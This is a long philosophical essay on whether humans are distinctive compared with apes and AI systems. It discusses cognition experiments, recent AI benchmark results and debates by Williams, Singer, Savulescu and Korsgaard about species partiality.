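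In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, Wolfendale gives an evolutionary argument for the importance of reason. Plant roots find water by chemical feedback, without any picture of the soil. Many animals have something like a picture of their surroundings and can choose between actions, but evolution has fitted them to solve particular kinds of problem. Reason, by contrast, is general. Nothing limits in advance what might follow from a sentence, so language can express information from any more specialised way of thinking and connect it with anything else.

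We evolved to judge how heavy things are on Earth, but the concept of mass, which physicists define by its relation to force and acceleration, lets us work out how they would behave on the Moon. Wolfendale concludes that reason lets us notice the limits of our inherited ways of thinking and change them. Since reason depends on rules rather than on a particular body, it could exist in entirely alien bodies.

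This suggests a reply to Roden's example. *The Revenge of Reason* (Wolfendale, 2026) describes reason as our ability to keep revising the rules by which we think and live. A hyperplastic agent could then be a reasoner with unusually good tools. If it can ask whether its Agenda is worth following, it is weighing reasons. If it can't, Wolfendale would deny that it is autonomous. According to *Artificial reason* (Newson, 2026), Wolfendale thinks that a system which solves problems without choosing them has goals only figuratively. He says this of current AI systems and, more controversially, of animals.

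It is a good reply to anyone who thinks that constant change by itself would put an agent beyond reason. But Wolfendale's history shows only how humans came to think so generally. It does not rule out that something else could do the same without language, as Roden's wordless thinkers would.

Language models are also a problem for Wolfendale. Newson points out that if language makes reason possible, one would expect Wolfendale to count them as rational. Wolfendale denies that they are, because he thinks they imitate the patterns of language without grasping its meaning. If so, fluent speech is not enough to identify a reasoner, and Newson asks why a lack of speech should be enough to rule animals out. The same question applies to posthumans, because if a machine can speak without reasoning, the rationalist needs some other way to recognise reason, and something that never speaks might then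 count as rational.

Wolfendale also limits how much revision he allows. According to Newson, Wolfendale holds that every autonomous being should care about its own freedom and that of others. Newson replies that such beings would have a final goal after all, which is to keep revising their goals. A hyperplastic agent might give up this goal along with the rest. Wolfendale could say that the agent would then no longer be autonomous, but this wouldn't settle what it could do.

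### What this means for AI successors

If the bounded view is true, AI successors would either be persons like us, able to give reasons and answer for what they did, or not be agents at all. We could argue and make agreements with successors who were persons, and blame them for breaking their word. Successors that were not agents would replace us without intending to, much as weeds take over an empty garden. They might still be able to suffer, since the bounded view covers only agency.

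If the bounded view is false, a successor could be a powerful agent that does not fit our moral categories, which are mostly for beings that can feel pain or choose how to live. A swarm whose experiences belonged to no self might not have a life that could go better or worse for it. A hyperplastic agent might not keep its wishes long enough for us to respect them or its promises long enough for us to rely on them. People might not know whether switching off such an agent would wrong anyone, and they would still have to ask separately whether its replacing us would be good.

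Transcendental humanism needs the bounded view, but if every possible agent must share a certain form of agency, that form cannot set humans apart from AI agents. Minimal humanism is compatible with either view. Even if every agent has to give reasons, humans and AI systems could differ in how they learn, what they remember and what they feel. If some agents never give reasons, humans would differ from those agents even more, but the difference would not place humans above them.

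## What the evidence says about human cognitive differences

Minimal humanism rests on claims about what humans can do and how they do it, which experiments can test. Psychologists have compared humans with apes for decades, and humans perform far better, though very young children outperform apes in fewer ways than one might expect. Comparisons with AI are much newer and can become outdated within months.

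### Apes and two-year-olds

A human brain is roughly three times the size of a great ape's. This may make people better at everything a brain does, from remembering to planning. Alternatively, children may have a particular gift for learning from other people and use it to acquire most of their other unusual abilities. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) call the second idea the cultural intelligence hypothesis and test it on children too young for school. The first idea predicts that these children will beat apes at everything, while the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that they will be ahead mainly in dealing with others.

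The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward after its container had moved, choosing the larger of two amounts and fetching something with a stick. The social tasks included copying a solution, using somebody's hint to find a reward and working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

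| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 percent on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children averaged 74 percent and the chimpanzees 36 percent. These results fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis well and are hard to reconcile with the idea that humans are better at everything from the start.

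The results for individual tasks are less consistent. With the stick, 74 percent of the chimpanzees got the reward, compared with 23 percent of the children. Apes also pointed to the right cup about as often as children. The children were better at using a noise to locate a reward, with 85 percent correct against the chimpanzees' 61 percent. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Much of the children's lead on social tasks also comes from copying, which the researchers measured with one task of three trials. Without that task, the gap between children and chimpanzees would shrink from 38 points to about 20.

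Humans tested both the children and the apes, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage because they were dealing with strangers of another species. Herrmann and colleagues answer much of this concern. They note that in earlier studies using these social tasks, apes did not perform significantly differently with a human than with another ape. The children were also shyer than the apes, and boldness was unrelated to social scores.

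The physical scores are harder to interpret. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to birds. If monkeys and ravens do about as well as chimpanzees, the tasks may be too easy to reveal differences in how these animals think. The finding that toddlers match chimpanzees would then be weaker evidence about toddlers than it first seems.

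### What culture adds

Adults can do far more than toddlers, and cumulative culture explains much of the difference. People keep what earlier generations worked out and add to it, so a teenager can use algebra she could never have invented. Michael Tomasello, who took part in the ape study, once suggested with a colleague that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have mental skills only a little different from those of other great apes.

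MacLean (2016) says we should separate the question of how cumulative culture has changed what humans can think about together from the question of how humans became so cultural in the first place. Chimpanzees also grow up in groups and learn some of their habits from one another, but they have not built up anything like algebra. So culture cannot be the whole explanation, and something about human children must let them take part in it.

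This matters for minimal humanism because the achievements usually cited as human, such as science, law and mathematics, are the work of communities over many generations, so they are a poor guide to how one person's mind differs from one chimpanzee's. The evidence from two-year-olds suggests a smaller initial difference, in how readily children learn from other people, that becomes huge over a lifetime in a human society.

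### The case for a difference in kind

Charles Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that he was wrong, and that the difference goes deeper than language or culture alone can explain. All animals notice when things look or sound alike, but humans also notice when two *relations* are alike. Preschool children can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though a bird looks nothing like a dog and a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

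Penn and colleagues claim that only humans reason about relations in this way. They argue that, as a result, only humans draw analogies between things that look different, and only humans explain events by causes nobody can see, such as forces and thoughts.

Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have all learned to tell whether two things are the same or different, which looks like an understanding of a relation. Some have passed a harder test, in which an animal shown a pair of identical objects must choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, and an animal shown a mismatched pair must choose another mismatched pair.

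Penn and colleagues answer that an animal could pass without an idea of sameness, by judging how varied each display is and picking one with about as much variety. Their best evidence is an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters then cut the first display to two icons, the people's performance hardly changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

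This fits a measure of variety called entropy. When every icon in a display is different, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of icons, so 16 icons give 4 bits and two give 1. When all the icons are identical, entropy is 0, however many there are. With two icons instead of 16, a baboon judging variety would find different icons much harder to tell from a display with no variety, but would have no more trouble with identical ones.

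This is good evidence about how those baboons solved the problem, but much weaker evidence for Penn and colleagues' conclusion that no animal has any grasp of abstract relations. Animals that fail a test may lack the ability, or they may lack the experience that people bring to it. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that nobody yet knows what experience leads children to think about relations, and that giving animals such experience might help them too.

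*Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* has the same problem. It tested whether apes can work out from the visible ends of a breadstick whether its hidden part is broken. Only one of twelve apes passed the first experiment. Slightly more passed after small changes to the procedure, but they could have learned a trick that required no inference. The others might have failed because they had no chance to learn how broken breadsticks move.

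Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, attributes the apparent gap instead to the extinction of all our closest relatives. If Neanderthals and earlier humans were still alive, we might see a series of small steps rather than one large one. That would be a problem for someone who believes in a human essence, but a minimal humanist can accept it because the gap between humans and other *living* animals remains, whatever its cause.

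Penn and colleagues' argument gives humanists little help in distinguishing people from machines. Even if reasoning about relations separates us from every other animal, we now share it with software. A current chatbot can explain why a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, and make up analogies about hypothetical forces.

### Calls, clues and pretend juice

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that apes could do three things many people had thought were unique to humans. The evidence is weak for one and fairly strong for another.

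The weak case is about combining calls. Language is compositional, meaning that we build the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its parts. A French cook is both French and a cook, but a terrible cook may be a wonderful person, because "terrible" modifies "cook" instead of describing the person separately. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, reported that wild bonobos combine all their types of call, and that in three combinations one call modifies the other in this way. For example, the researchers interpreted one hoot as "pay attention to me", another as "I am excited", and the two together as a call for attention from a bonobo in distress.

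They inferred these meanings from what was going on when the bonobos called. For each of 735 observations of 30 bonobos, they recorded which of 336 features were present, such as what the caller was doing and what the others did next. They then made a kind of map on which calls from similar situations lie close together, and compared where the combinations and the single calls fell.

Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, ran the same analysis on random data in which the calls had no meaning. The analysis still found at least one significant result in 34.5 percent of the simulations, and in 84.3 percent when they kept the gaps in the original records. They also shuffled the labels on the real calls 10,000 times. The shuffled labels separated the types of call at least as well as the true ones about 26 percent of the time, so the true separation could easily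 be due to chance.

That is a serious problem for the original claim, especially since some combinations appeared only five times in the data, but it does not prove that the calls are meaningless. The shuffling test failed to separate even the types of call in general. It would be surprising if bonobos used all their calls in the same situations, so the test may have too little data to find real differences. Similar calls in other species also have an alternative explanation. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* discusses birds that mob a predator when they hear an alarm call followed by a gathering call. The birds may hear two separate messages, "danger" and "come here", and act on both.

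For now, the finding hardly narrows the gap between animal calls and human language. Even Simon Townsend, one of the original researchers, told reporters he would never say bonobos have language, according to Smithsonian magazine's *There Might Be Something Human in the Way Bonobos Communicate*. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up with people and learned to communicate by pointing at symbols, provides better evidence. He could tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil", as *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* recounts, although he seems to have struggled with sentences whose parts nest inside one another.

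The evidence that chimpanzees can revise their beliefs is much stronger. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, hid food in one of two places and gave chimpanzees a clue to where it was. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. After choosing a place, the chimpanzees got a clue pointing to the other one and chose again. They mostly changed their minds when the new clue was stronger than the old one and kept to their choice when it was weaker.

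An animal could do this by following whichever clue made the stronger impression, without weighing evidence. So the researchers also tested how chimpanzees respond when a clue is discredited. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference talk, describes this experiment with 22 chimpanzees. After a chimpanzee chose a container because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which would explain the noise and remove the reason to expect food, or a leaf, which doesn't rattle, so something else must have made the noise. The chimpanzees switched containers significantly more often after seeing the stone. The same happened in a visual version, in which the "food" they had seen turned out to be a picture of an apple.

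The leaf is a good control because it is no more edible than the stone. To treat the two differently, a chimpanzee needs some idea of what made the noise. Penn and colleagues could say that chimpanzees have merely learned to associate stones with rattling, but the result is still some evidence against the view that animals never reason about hidden causes, and against Davidson's claim that only creatures with a language can grasp that they might be wrong.

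In another experiment from the talk, chimpanzees saw a competitor choose the opposite place from them. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. This result only just reached significance (p = .043), so the experiment needs repeating. Hanna Schleihauf, one of the researchers, thinks conversation is what remains special about human reasoning. "We give and ask for reasons," she said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. Her wording is close to Brandom's, but she is making a claim about how people improve their beliefs, which psychologists can test.

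The third study, Bastos and Krupenye's (2026) *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested pretence with something like a child's tea party. An experimenter pretended to fill two empty transparent cups from an empty jug, pretended to pour one cup back into the jug, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. According to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, he chose the right cup 68 percent of the time, with no reward for being right. He did about as well with a pretend grape. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice 77.8 percent of the time, so he probably did not believe that the empty cups were full.

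Daniel Povinelli, who co-wrote *Darwin's mistake*, was not convinced, and told Scientific American in *Do apes have an imagination?* that Kanzi might just have noticed which cup the experimenter had left alone. The psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science that two-year-olds also start pretend games themselves, such as drinking from empty cups, which Kanzi did not do in the study. Kanzi was also a single, very unusual animal. The experiment may show what an ape can learn to follow after a life among people, but it is weak evidence about typical bonobos. The claim that humans typically pretend and other apes don't would still hold, in a weaker form.

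### Differences that AI has closed

Research on apes moves slowly, and apes hardly change from one decade to the next, but AI models change so fast that a true statement about them can be false by the time it is in print. In a March 2026 paper, Klowden and Tao wrote that an AI system working alone could not yet settle deep mathematical conjectures, but AI systems have since done so. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported that the model of that name helped to solve long-standing open problems. The model also scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

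A humanist might have felt safer basing a claim of human distinctiveness on tasks that require adapting to something new. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that players must learn by exploring, seemed to test this ability when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. People could solve every game, while the best AI model the foundation tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent.

In *GPT-6 Astra*, Willison (2026) dates the end of this difference to 3 September, when OpenAI's new model scored 99.9 percent. The model also learned quickly. According to R&D World, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of the levels it completed, and about half as many per level on average.

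The model used a great deal of computation, and it got this score with an adapter that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Neither fact is enough to defend the old claim. People playing a new game can also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. One could still say that people learn such games more cheaply, but that is a claim about cost, and the cost of computing a given result tends to fall.

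### What AI models still do less well

People still seem to have an advantage over AI models in choosing good problems, as distinct from solving them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models to read pairs of proposals for AI safety research and say which one experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers who supplied the answers first discussed their disagreements, and the test includes only 92 pairs about which they felt strongly. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these answers 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

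With only 92 pairs, though, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about ten points, so the model may be little better than guessing. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also estimated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. The judges and the model might both do better with more time.

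A much larger study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), looked at the ideas models come up with themselves. It gave AI agents the published literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals, more than 90,000 in total. It then compared these with the papers human researchers in the area published in 2026. The models were fairly good at finding the topics people went on to study, but much worse at finding the particular approaches people took.

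A model could miss those approaches because it generated better ones, but expert ratings make this less likely. Reviewers who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially on how likely the work was to succeed. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. Still, they were comparing proposals with finished papers, and researchers usually drop their worst ideas before they publish.

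Using such tests to defend human distinctiveness has a deeper problem. *TASTE* treats whatever experienced researchers prefer as the right answer, so a model that judged proposals better than they did would lose marks every time it disagreed with them. The test can show that models do not share our taste, but showing that our taste is better would require carrying out the proposals and seeing which ones worked.

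Learning from little data is another candidate. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large language model, though the comparison is not quite fair because evolution prepared the child's brain over millions of years. But a trained model can now learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. A humanist therefore has to make the narrower claim that humans need less data to become competent in the first place.

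### The shrinking list and the Copernican view

Chess, conversation and mathematics no longer seem distinctively human, so one may wonder whether it is worth making the claim for research taste. Klowden and Tao write that people abandoned chess as a test of intelligence once computers could win by searching through possible moves. They suggest that one can still test for understanding by asking for a coherent explanation and defence of how a proof or a painting came about, but then ask whether we would change the test again if a machine could do that too.

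Klowden and Tao warn against a "god of the gaps" view of intelligence. The phrase comes from theology, where it describes believers who see God in whatever science has not yet explained, so that God's role shrinks with every discovery. A humanist who defines *real* intelligence as whatever machines still lack makes the same mistake. Klowden and Tao add that such a person applies a double standard. People also succeed by luck or by rote, and we forgive them, but when a machine does so, we take it as proof that it understands nothing.

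The warning against "god of the gaps" arguments is sound, but it does not imply that every remaining difference between humans and AI is illusory. "Current models are worse than experts at choosing research" is a legitimate finding. It becomes a god of the gaps argument only if someone uses it to support a special status for humans and, once it is out of date, replaces it with another finding without admitting that anything has changed.

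Klowden and Tao also reject the opposite reaction, that human thinking no longer matters because machines will do it better. Chess is their counterexample. No grandmaster has been able to beat the best programs for decades, yet people still play, because most of them had reasons for playing other than being the best in the world. They also use the programs to train and explore new ideas.

Their own proposal, the Copernican view, compares human intelligence to the Earth, one planet among many. We care more about what happens on Earth than on Mars, which is consistent with the same laws of physics applying to both. In the same way, they say, we can be most interested in human intelligence without putting it at the centre.

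The analogy works well against the idea that intelligence must have a centre, but it is less helpful for judging how much humans differ from machines. The Earth obeys the same laws as Mars, but it has oceans and forests, which matter to anyone choosing where to live. Klowden and Tao expect many differences between human and artificial intelligence, and the Copernican view is only a reason not to assume in advance that those differences favour us. Klowden and Tao also say that other planets would matter to their own inhabitants, but it is an open question whether anything matters to an AI.

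### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks comparisons like these start from a wrong assumption. Her essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* describes an exchange with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in 2023. She asked him how a system with no empathy, moral intelligence or self-awareness could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. He responded by asking whether she thought her brain wasn't a machine.

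Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work". Vallor objects that being human is not a set of tasks. Someone who plays with their child is not looking for the most efficient solution. We don't call a cheetah superhuman because it runs faster than we do, and Superman is superhuman only because he also loves, grieves and doubts even more than we do. Calling a machine that feels nothing superhuman, she argues, encourages people to see themselves as slow and inefficient machines.

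Bengio's question doesn't settle this, because even if the brain is a machine, it might do much more than complete tasks. But people also use "superhuman" more narrowly. Klowden and Tao write of AI's super-human performance in *some* tasks, and readers don't take this to mean that a chess program has a richer life than its opponent. The problem arises when people call AI "superhuman" without qualification because it is superhuman at many tasks.

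Vallor also asserts that AI systems have no experiences and cannot think about what their words mean. She gives little argument for this, and machines may eventually master some of what she says they lack, as they mastered chess. Self-reflection and moral judgement are partly skills, so a test might one day show that a machine does them well. But good performance would not settle whether a machine feels anything. Her best point, which doesn't depend on these claims, is that a list of tasks leaves out things people value for their own sake, so no score on the list could show that a machine has more of what matters in a human life.

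### What could overturn a claim about humans

The claims that humanists make about human distinctiveness fall into three groups, according to what it would take to prove them wrong.

Claims about performance say that humans can do something that others can't, or do it better. They are the most informative because they help you predict results. If experts judge research proposals better than AI does, a funding agency has a reason to keep its experts. But a new model can suddenly refute such a claim, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. Claims about apes last longer, though a clever experiment with a stone and a leaf can refute even those. A careful humanist will therefore specify which humans and which machines they mean, and give a date. That makes the claim safer but less interesting, since few people would base a philosophy on how AI models performed at a particular time, such as November 2026.

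Other claims are about how an ability arises. A child learns to speak over several years, with a body that gets hungry and tired, from people who care whether she succeeds. A language model does not learn this way. This difference remains however well the model speaks, and would disappear only if someone made a machine that grew up in much the same way as a child. But we can infer much less from it about what the machine can do, since things with different origins can share an ability, as birds and planes both fly.

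Culture is a less secure part of this group than it looks. Herrmann and colleagues argued that children need special social skills to absorb what their group knows, but language models have absorbed much of the same knowledge from text. Since there is more than one way to acquire a culture, a humanist has to claim that growing up in it makes a difference. It may. Perhaps research taste comes from years of watching one's own experiments fail, and reading about other people's successes is a poor substitute. If so, knowing how an ability arose would help predict performance, which would make the claim more informative. The claim would also be easier to refute, since a model with good taste and no such history would refute it.

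Finally, some claims are about history and relationships, such as that human beings painted the caves at Lascaux, that they wrote the books from which language models learned, or that a particular woman is your mother. No test result could make these claims false, because they are not about ability. Even if a machine wrote better books tomorrow, people would still have written the earlier ones. Machines may come to have histories and relationships of their own, but those would not replace ours.

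These claims about history and relationships are safe because they involve so little comparison between humans and anything else. Every species, rats included, has a history that no other species shares. The claims also cannot support a minimal humanism by themselves, because anyone who relies on them is arguing about whom we have reason to care for rather than what humans are like.

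## Whether humans can matter specially without mattering to the universe

Someone who cares more about her own mother than about other people's mothers need not think her mother ranks above them. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) defended a similar attitude towards humanity, on which humans can matter specially to one another even if they have no special importance to the universe. If he was right, humanists can give up the claim that humans have the highest status and still have a reason to put humans first.

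### No cosmic point of view

People have disagreed about how important humans are to the universe. Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch thought humans splendid and therefore very important. Martin Luther thought them wretched, but believed that their wretchedness was a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell, dwelling on our short lives and tiny planet, seemed to put human importance close to zero. Williams argues that even Russell was assuming a cosmic point of view from which human importance could be measured. If there is no such point of view, humans can't be important or unimportant from it, and the size of the universe is no reason to feel crushed.

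That leaves the human point of view, from which human beings matter a great deal. Someone who rescues a child before a dog may believe that children are more important *to us* without believing that they are more important in an absolute sense.

The harder complaint is that "she's human" is no more a reason to favour someone than "he's white" is a reason to give a man a job. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher and the best-known critic of our treatment of animals, calls the preference for humans speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. Williams answered that this preference works differently. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they seldom stopped at "she's a woman", but added a claim that looked relevant, such as the false claim that women were less intelligent. He argued that we accept "it's a human being" as a reason without any further claim. If people are in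 a burning building, we send the fire brigade without asking what abilities they have.

Williams also doubted that any further reason would help. Humans have literature and technology, but it's hard to see why that would be a reason to eat pigs and not people, unless it is better for the world to contain literature than to contain whatever pigs do, which would bring back the cosmic scale. He made the same argument against Singer, who thinks that killing is more serious when the victim is self-aware, rational or autonomous, and would check each individual for these properties. Williams asked why they should matter if being human does not. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, because we also value that.

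This argument shows that Singer's list needs a defence as much as Williams's loyalty does. It is less convincing about suffering, the foundation of Singer's ethics, because a pig in pain minds the pain whatever humans value.

### The benevolent aliens

Williams thought we seldom notice our loyalty to our species because no other species can argue with us about it, so he imagined visitors who could. They are reasonable, kind, not bad-looking, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities.

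Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. Williams compares the resisters to a people, such as the Basques, defending their identity against assimilation. Their loyalty would be an ethical idea, open to dispute like any other. He thinks we already rely on the same idea when we send the fire brigade.

Collaborators would appeal to principles that any rational being could share. By those principles, the best course might be for the two species simply to leave each other alone. But if they had to live together, it might be the aliens' plan, or something worse. Suppose the aliens, well informed and fair-minded, conclude that humans are beyond reform and that this part of the universe won't improve until they are gone. Someone who has renounced every preference for humans couldn't rule out that her reluctance to agree was just another prejudice. Williams wrote that the only question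 left would then be "Which side are you on?"

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) quotes Singer as answering, "I'm on the side that does what is right," and dismissing the contrary feeling as a tribal instinct. Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would decide to remove us, but if one rightly did, he thinks we should accept the decision. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu answered that people could resist out of self-interest, even where morality required them to give up their lives. Grau rightly objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether they could resist with a good *moral* conscience.

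Singer's answer is consistent, but it assumes that loyalty has no part in deciding what is right. A father who won't give up his child for the greater good need not think he is doing wrong. The resisters also have more arguments than Williams gives them. Someone with no special loyalty to humans could still hold that nobody may kill or remake rational beings without their consent. That principle would protect the aliens from us as well, so it is hardly a human prejudice. Williams doubts that universal principles would guarantee us even toleration, but he doesn't show that they wouldn't.

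Loyalty becomes more important when we can't settle a question by appealing to consent. If the aliens only *offered* to change us, or to take our place once we had peacefully died out, we would still have to decide whether to agree.

### The parallel with racism

Savulescu denies that favouring humans differs in structure from racism. He argues that racists could favour their own race without offering any excuse, and humanists could offer bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes do work, not how they must. That reading is fair, but it doesn't help Williams much. He admitted that the difference in structure doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice, and offering no excuse for a prejudice doesn't make it any better.

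Williams had a better reply. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is ignoring people who can speak for themselves. Other animals can't ask us for a justification or assess the one we give, so how we should treat them is the only question there can be. This difference is important, but it disappears once the other side can talk, so the reply works for pigs but not for the aliens Williams imagined. He was careful to say that he was describing this planet as it was then. A chatbot can now dispute any principle we put to it, though that doesn't settle whether it has anything at stake.

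Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) argue in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* that belonging to the same group isn't enough to justify partiality, and that the attachment must also be valuable in some way. In their example, two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, and you can't save all three. Most people think you may save your brother. But you couldn't justify saving one stranger instead of two by saying that he was of your race.

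Pugh and colleagues also discuss G. A. Cohen, who reached a view like Williams's through a different argument. He defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with better ones. A family may keep a shaky old dining table because a grandfather built it. Cohen thought we have a similar reason to preserve human beings, faults included, simply because "they are us". He accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason. Pugh and colleagues suspect that Cohen's bias may be only a preference for the status quo, so they turn to the partiality people show to family and friends. They conclude that partiality for humanity, if we can defend it at all, could at most limit how far people should enhance themselves.

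Cohen's version is still easier to defend than simply saying that someone is human, because it explains what the loyalty is a response to. But a shared past can't be the whole explanation, since members of a race can claim one too. Loyalty to humanity has the advantage of including every human being, so nobody can use it to oppress other people. They could still use it against an alien or a thinking machine, and would then owe the alien or machine a reason.

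### What "human" means

Savulescu also objects that species membership is morally arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He thinks we would hardly care if we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, so species can't be what matters to us.

Grau answers that the ordinary moral concept of a human being is much older than genetics. It is the idea of a kind we belong to, and our silicon neighbours would obviously belong to it too. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau reports that she too doubts Williams had a simple biological concept in mind.

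The reply succeeds, but if the silicon neighbours are human because they have lived among us as people, then our loyalty doesn't depend on biology, which humanists may not like. A machine that had grown up in a family and buried its parents might have a claim to that loyalty, though one that left the factory last week would not. Grau doesn't say how far the ordinary concept of a human being extends.

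Savulescu also argues that we value being a person, with a certain kind of mind, rather than being human. As evidence, he notes that doctors remove feeding tubes from patients in a persistent vegetative state. Grau replies with the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't think or feel, so if only mental capacities counted, there would be little reason to treat it so differently from a side of beef. Grau also cites Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that we think a child has a right to learn a language, while even a chimpanzee clever enough to learn one has no such right.

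These examples show how deeply the idea of a human being is embedded in ordinary life, but not that we are right to live this way. Jeff McMahan, who like Singer would judge each individual by its own characteristics, accepts that his view has trouble justifying our funeral customs and asks whether the customs should change. Diamond later defended Williams's essay at length, arguing that Singer and McMahan had misunderstood it and connecting it with Williams's general distrust of moral theories. Someone who shares that distrust can be more certain of a practice this deep than of any theory that condemns it. McMahan trusts the theory more, and Grau suspects that neither side will ever persuade the other.

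### Reasons and what people happen to care about

On Williams's account, humans matter because they matter to us. Savulescu says this implies that parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Savulescu thinks reasons come from the value of things themselves, so everyone has a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad.

Grau shows that this is too crude. For Williams, a person has a reason to do something if sound deliberation could lead them to it from the motivations they already have. Those motivations include loyalties and habits of feeling as well as desires, and the deliberation can involve imagination. So a neglectful father may well have a reason he hasn't noticed. Grau adds that even if Savulescu is right that some reasons don't depend on our motivations, one of them might be a reason to care about human beings.

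So this dispute can't settle whether humans deserve special concern, but it shows a limit to Williams's defence. Someone might feel nothing for humanity, be glad to see it replaced, and not change her mind however carefully she thought about it. On his view she isn't overlooking any reason, so the rest of us could oppose her but couldn't tell her that she had made a mistake.

To correct such one-sided concern, utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that taking in all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu both reply that the observer would take in happiness too. Grau doubts that this would help, and recalls Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks his brother whether he would create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death.

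Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument here. A health official can judge that one epidemic is worse than another without feeling every death, and an imaginary observer can help us check for bias in the same way. But Williams also asked how the observer's verdict bears on what each of us should do. The observer would see a great deal of suffering that wild animals cause one another. Williams thought it was crazy to suggest that we should police nature, and he found utilitarian explanations of why we needn't do so unconvincing.

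### Korsgaard's question: important to whom?

Christine Korsgaard also rejects the cosmic scale, but she draws a more demanding conclusion about animals. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she argues that anything important must be important *to* some creature, and anything good must be good *for* one. She calls such value "tethered". Anyone who says that humans matter more than other animals therefore has to say to whom. Humans may matter more to themselves, but rabbits presumably matter more to rabbits. Even if God preferred us, that would show only that we matter more to God, unless someone could explain why God's preference settles what matters absolutely.

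Korsgaard still allows that something can be absolutely good if it is good from every point of view. But human welfare could then be absolutely more important than a hen's only if it mattered more even from the hen's point of view. That would make sense if the whole world existed for the sake of human good and everything in it somehow strove towards that end, which hardly anyone now believes. The abstract of *Are People More Important than the Other Animals?*, a chapter of her book *Fellow Creatures*, therefore calls the claim of superior human importance "not so much false as (nearly) incoherent".

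Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, rejects two other arguments that humans are superior to animals. The first is that humans are moral and animals are not. She replies that moral standards don't apply to animals, so animals can't fail to meet them. The second is that human lives are better because they contain art and science. She replies that what is good for a creature depends on its nature, so a cow loses nothing by being unable to enjoy music.

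Korsgaard also uses Kant's idea of dignity to argue against his view of animals. For Kant, something with dignity, unlike something with a price, cannot be exchanged for something of equal worth. Korsgaard's *On the Value of People and Animals* argues that if what happens to an animal matters for its own sake, the animal has dignity too. Dignity isn't a quantity, so nobody can have more of it than anyone else. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of her book *Fellow Creatures*, she denies that humans are "the universe's darlings".

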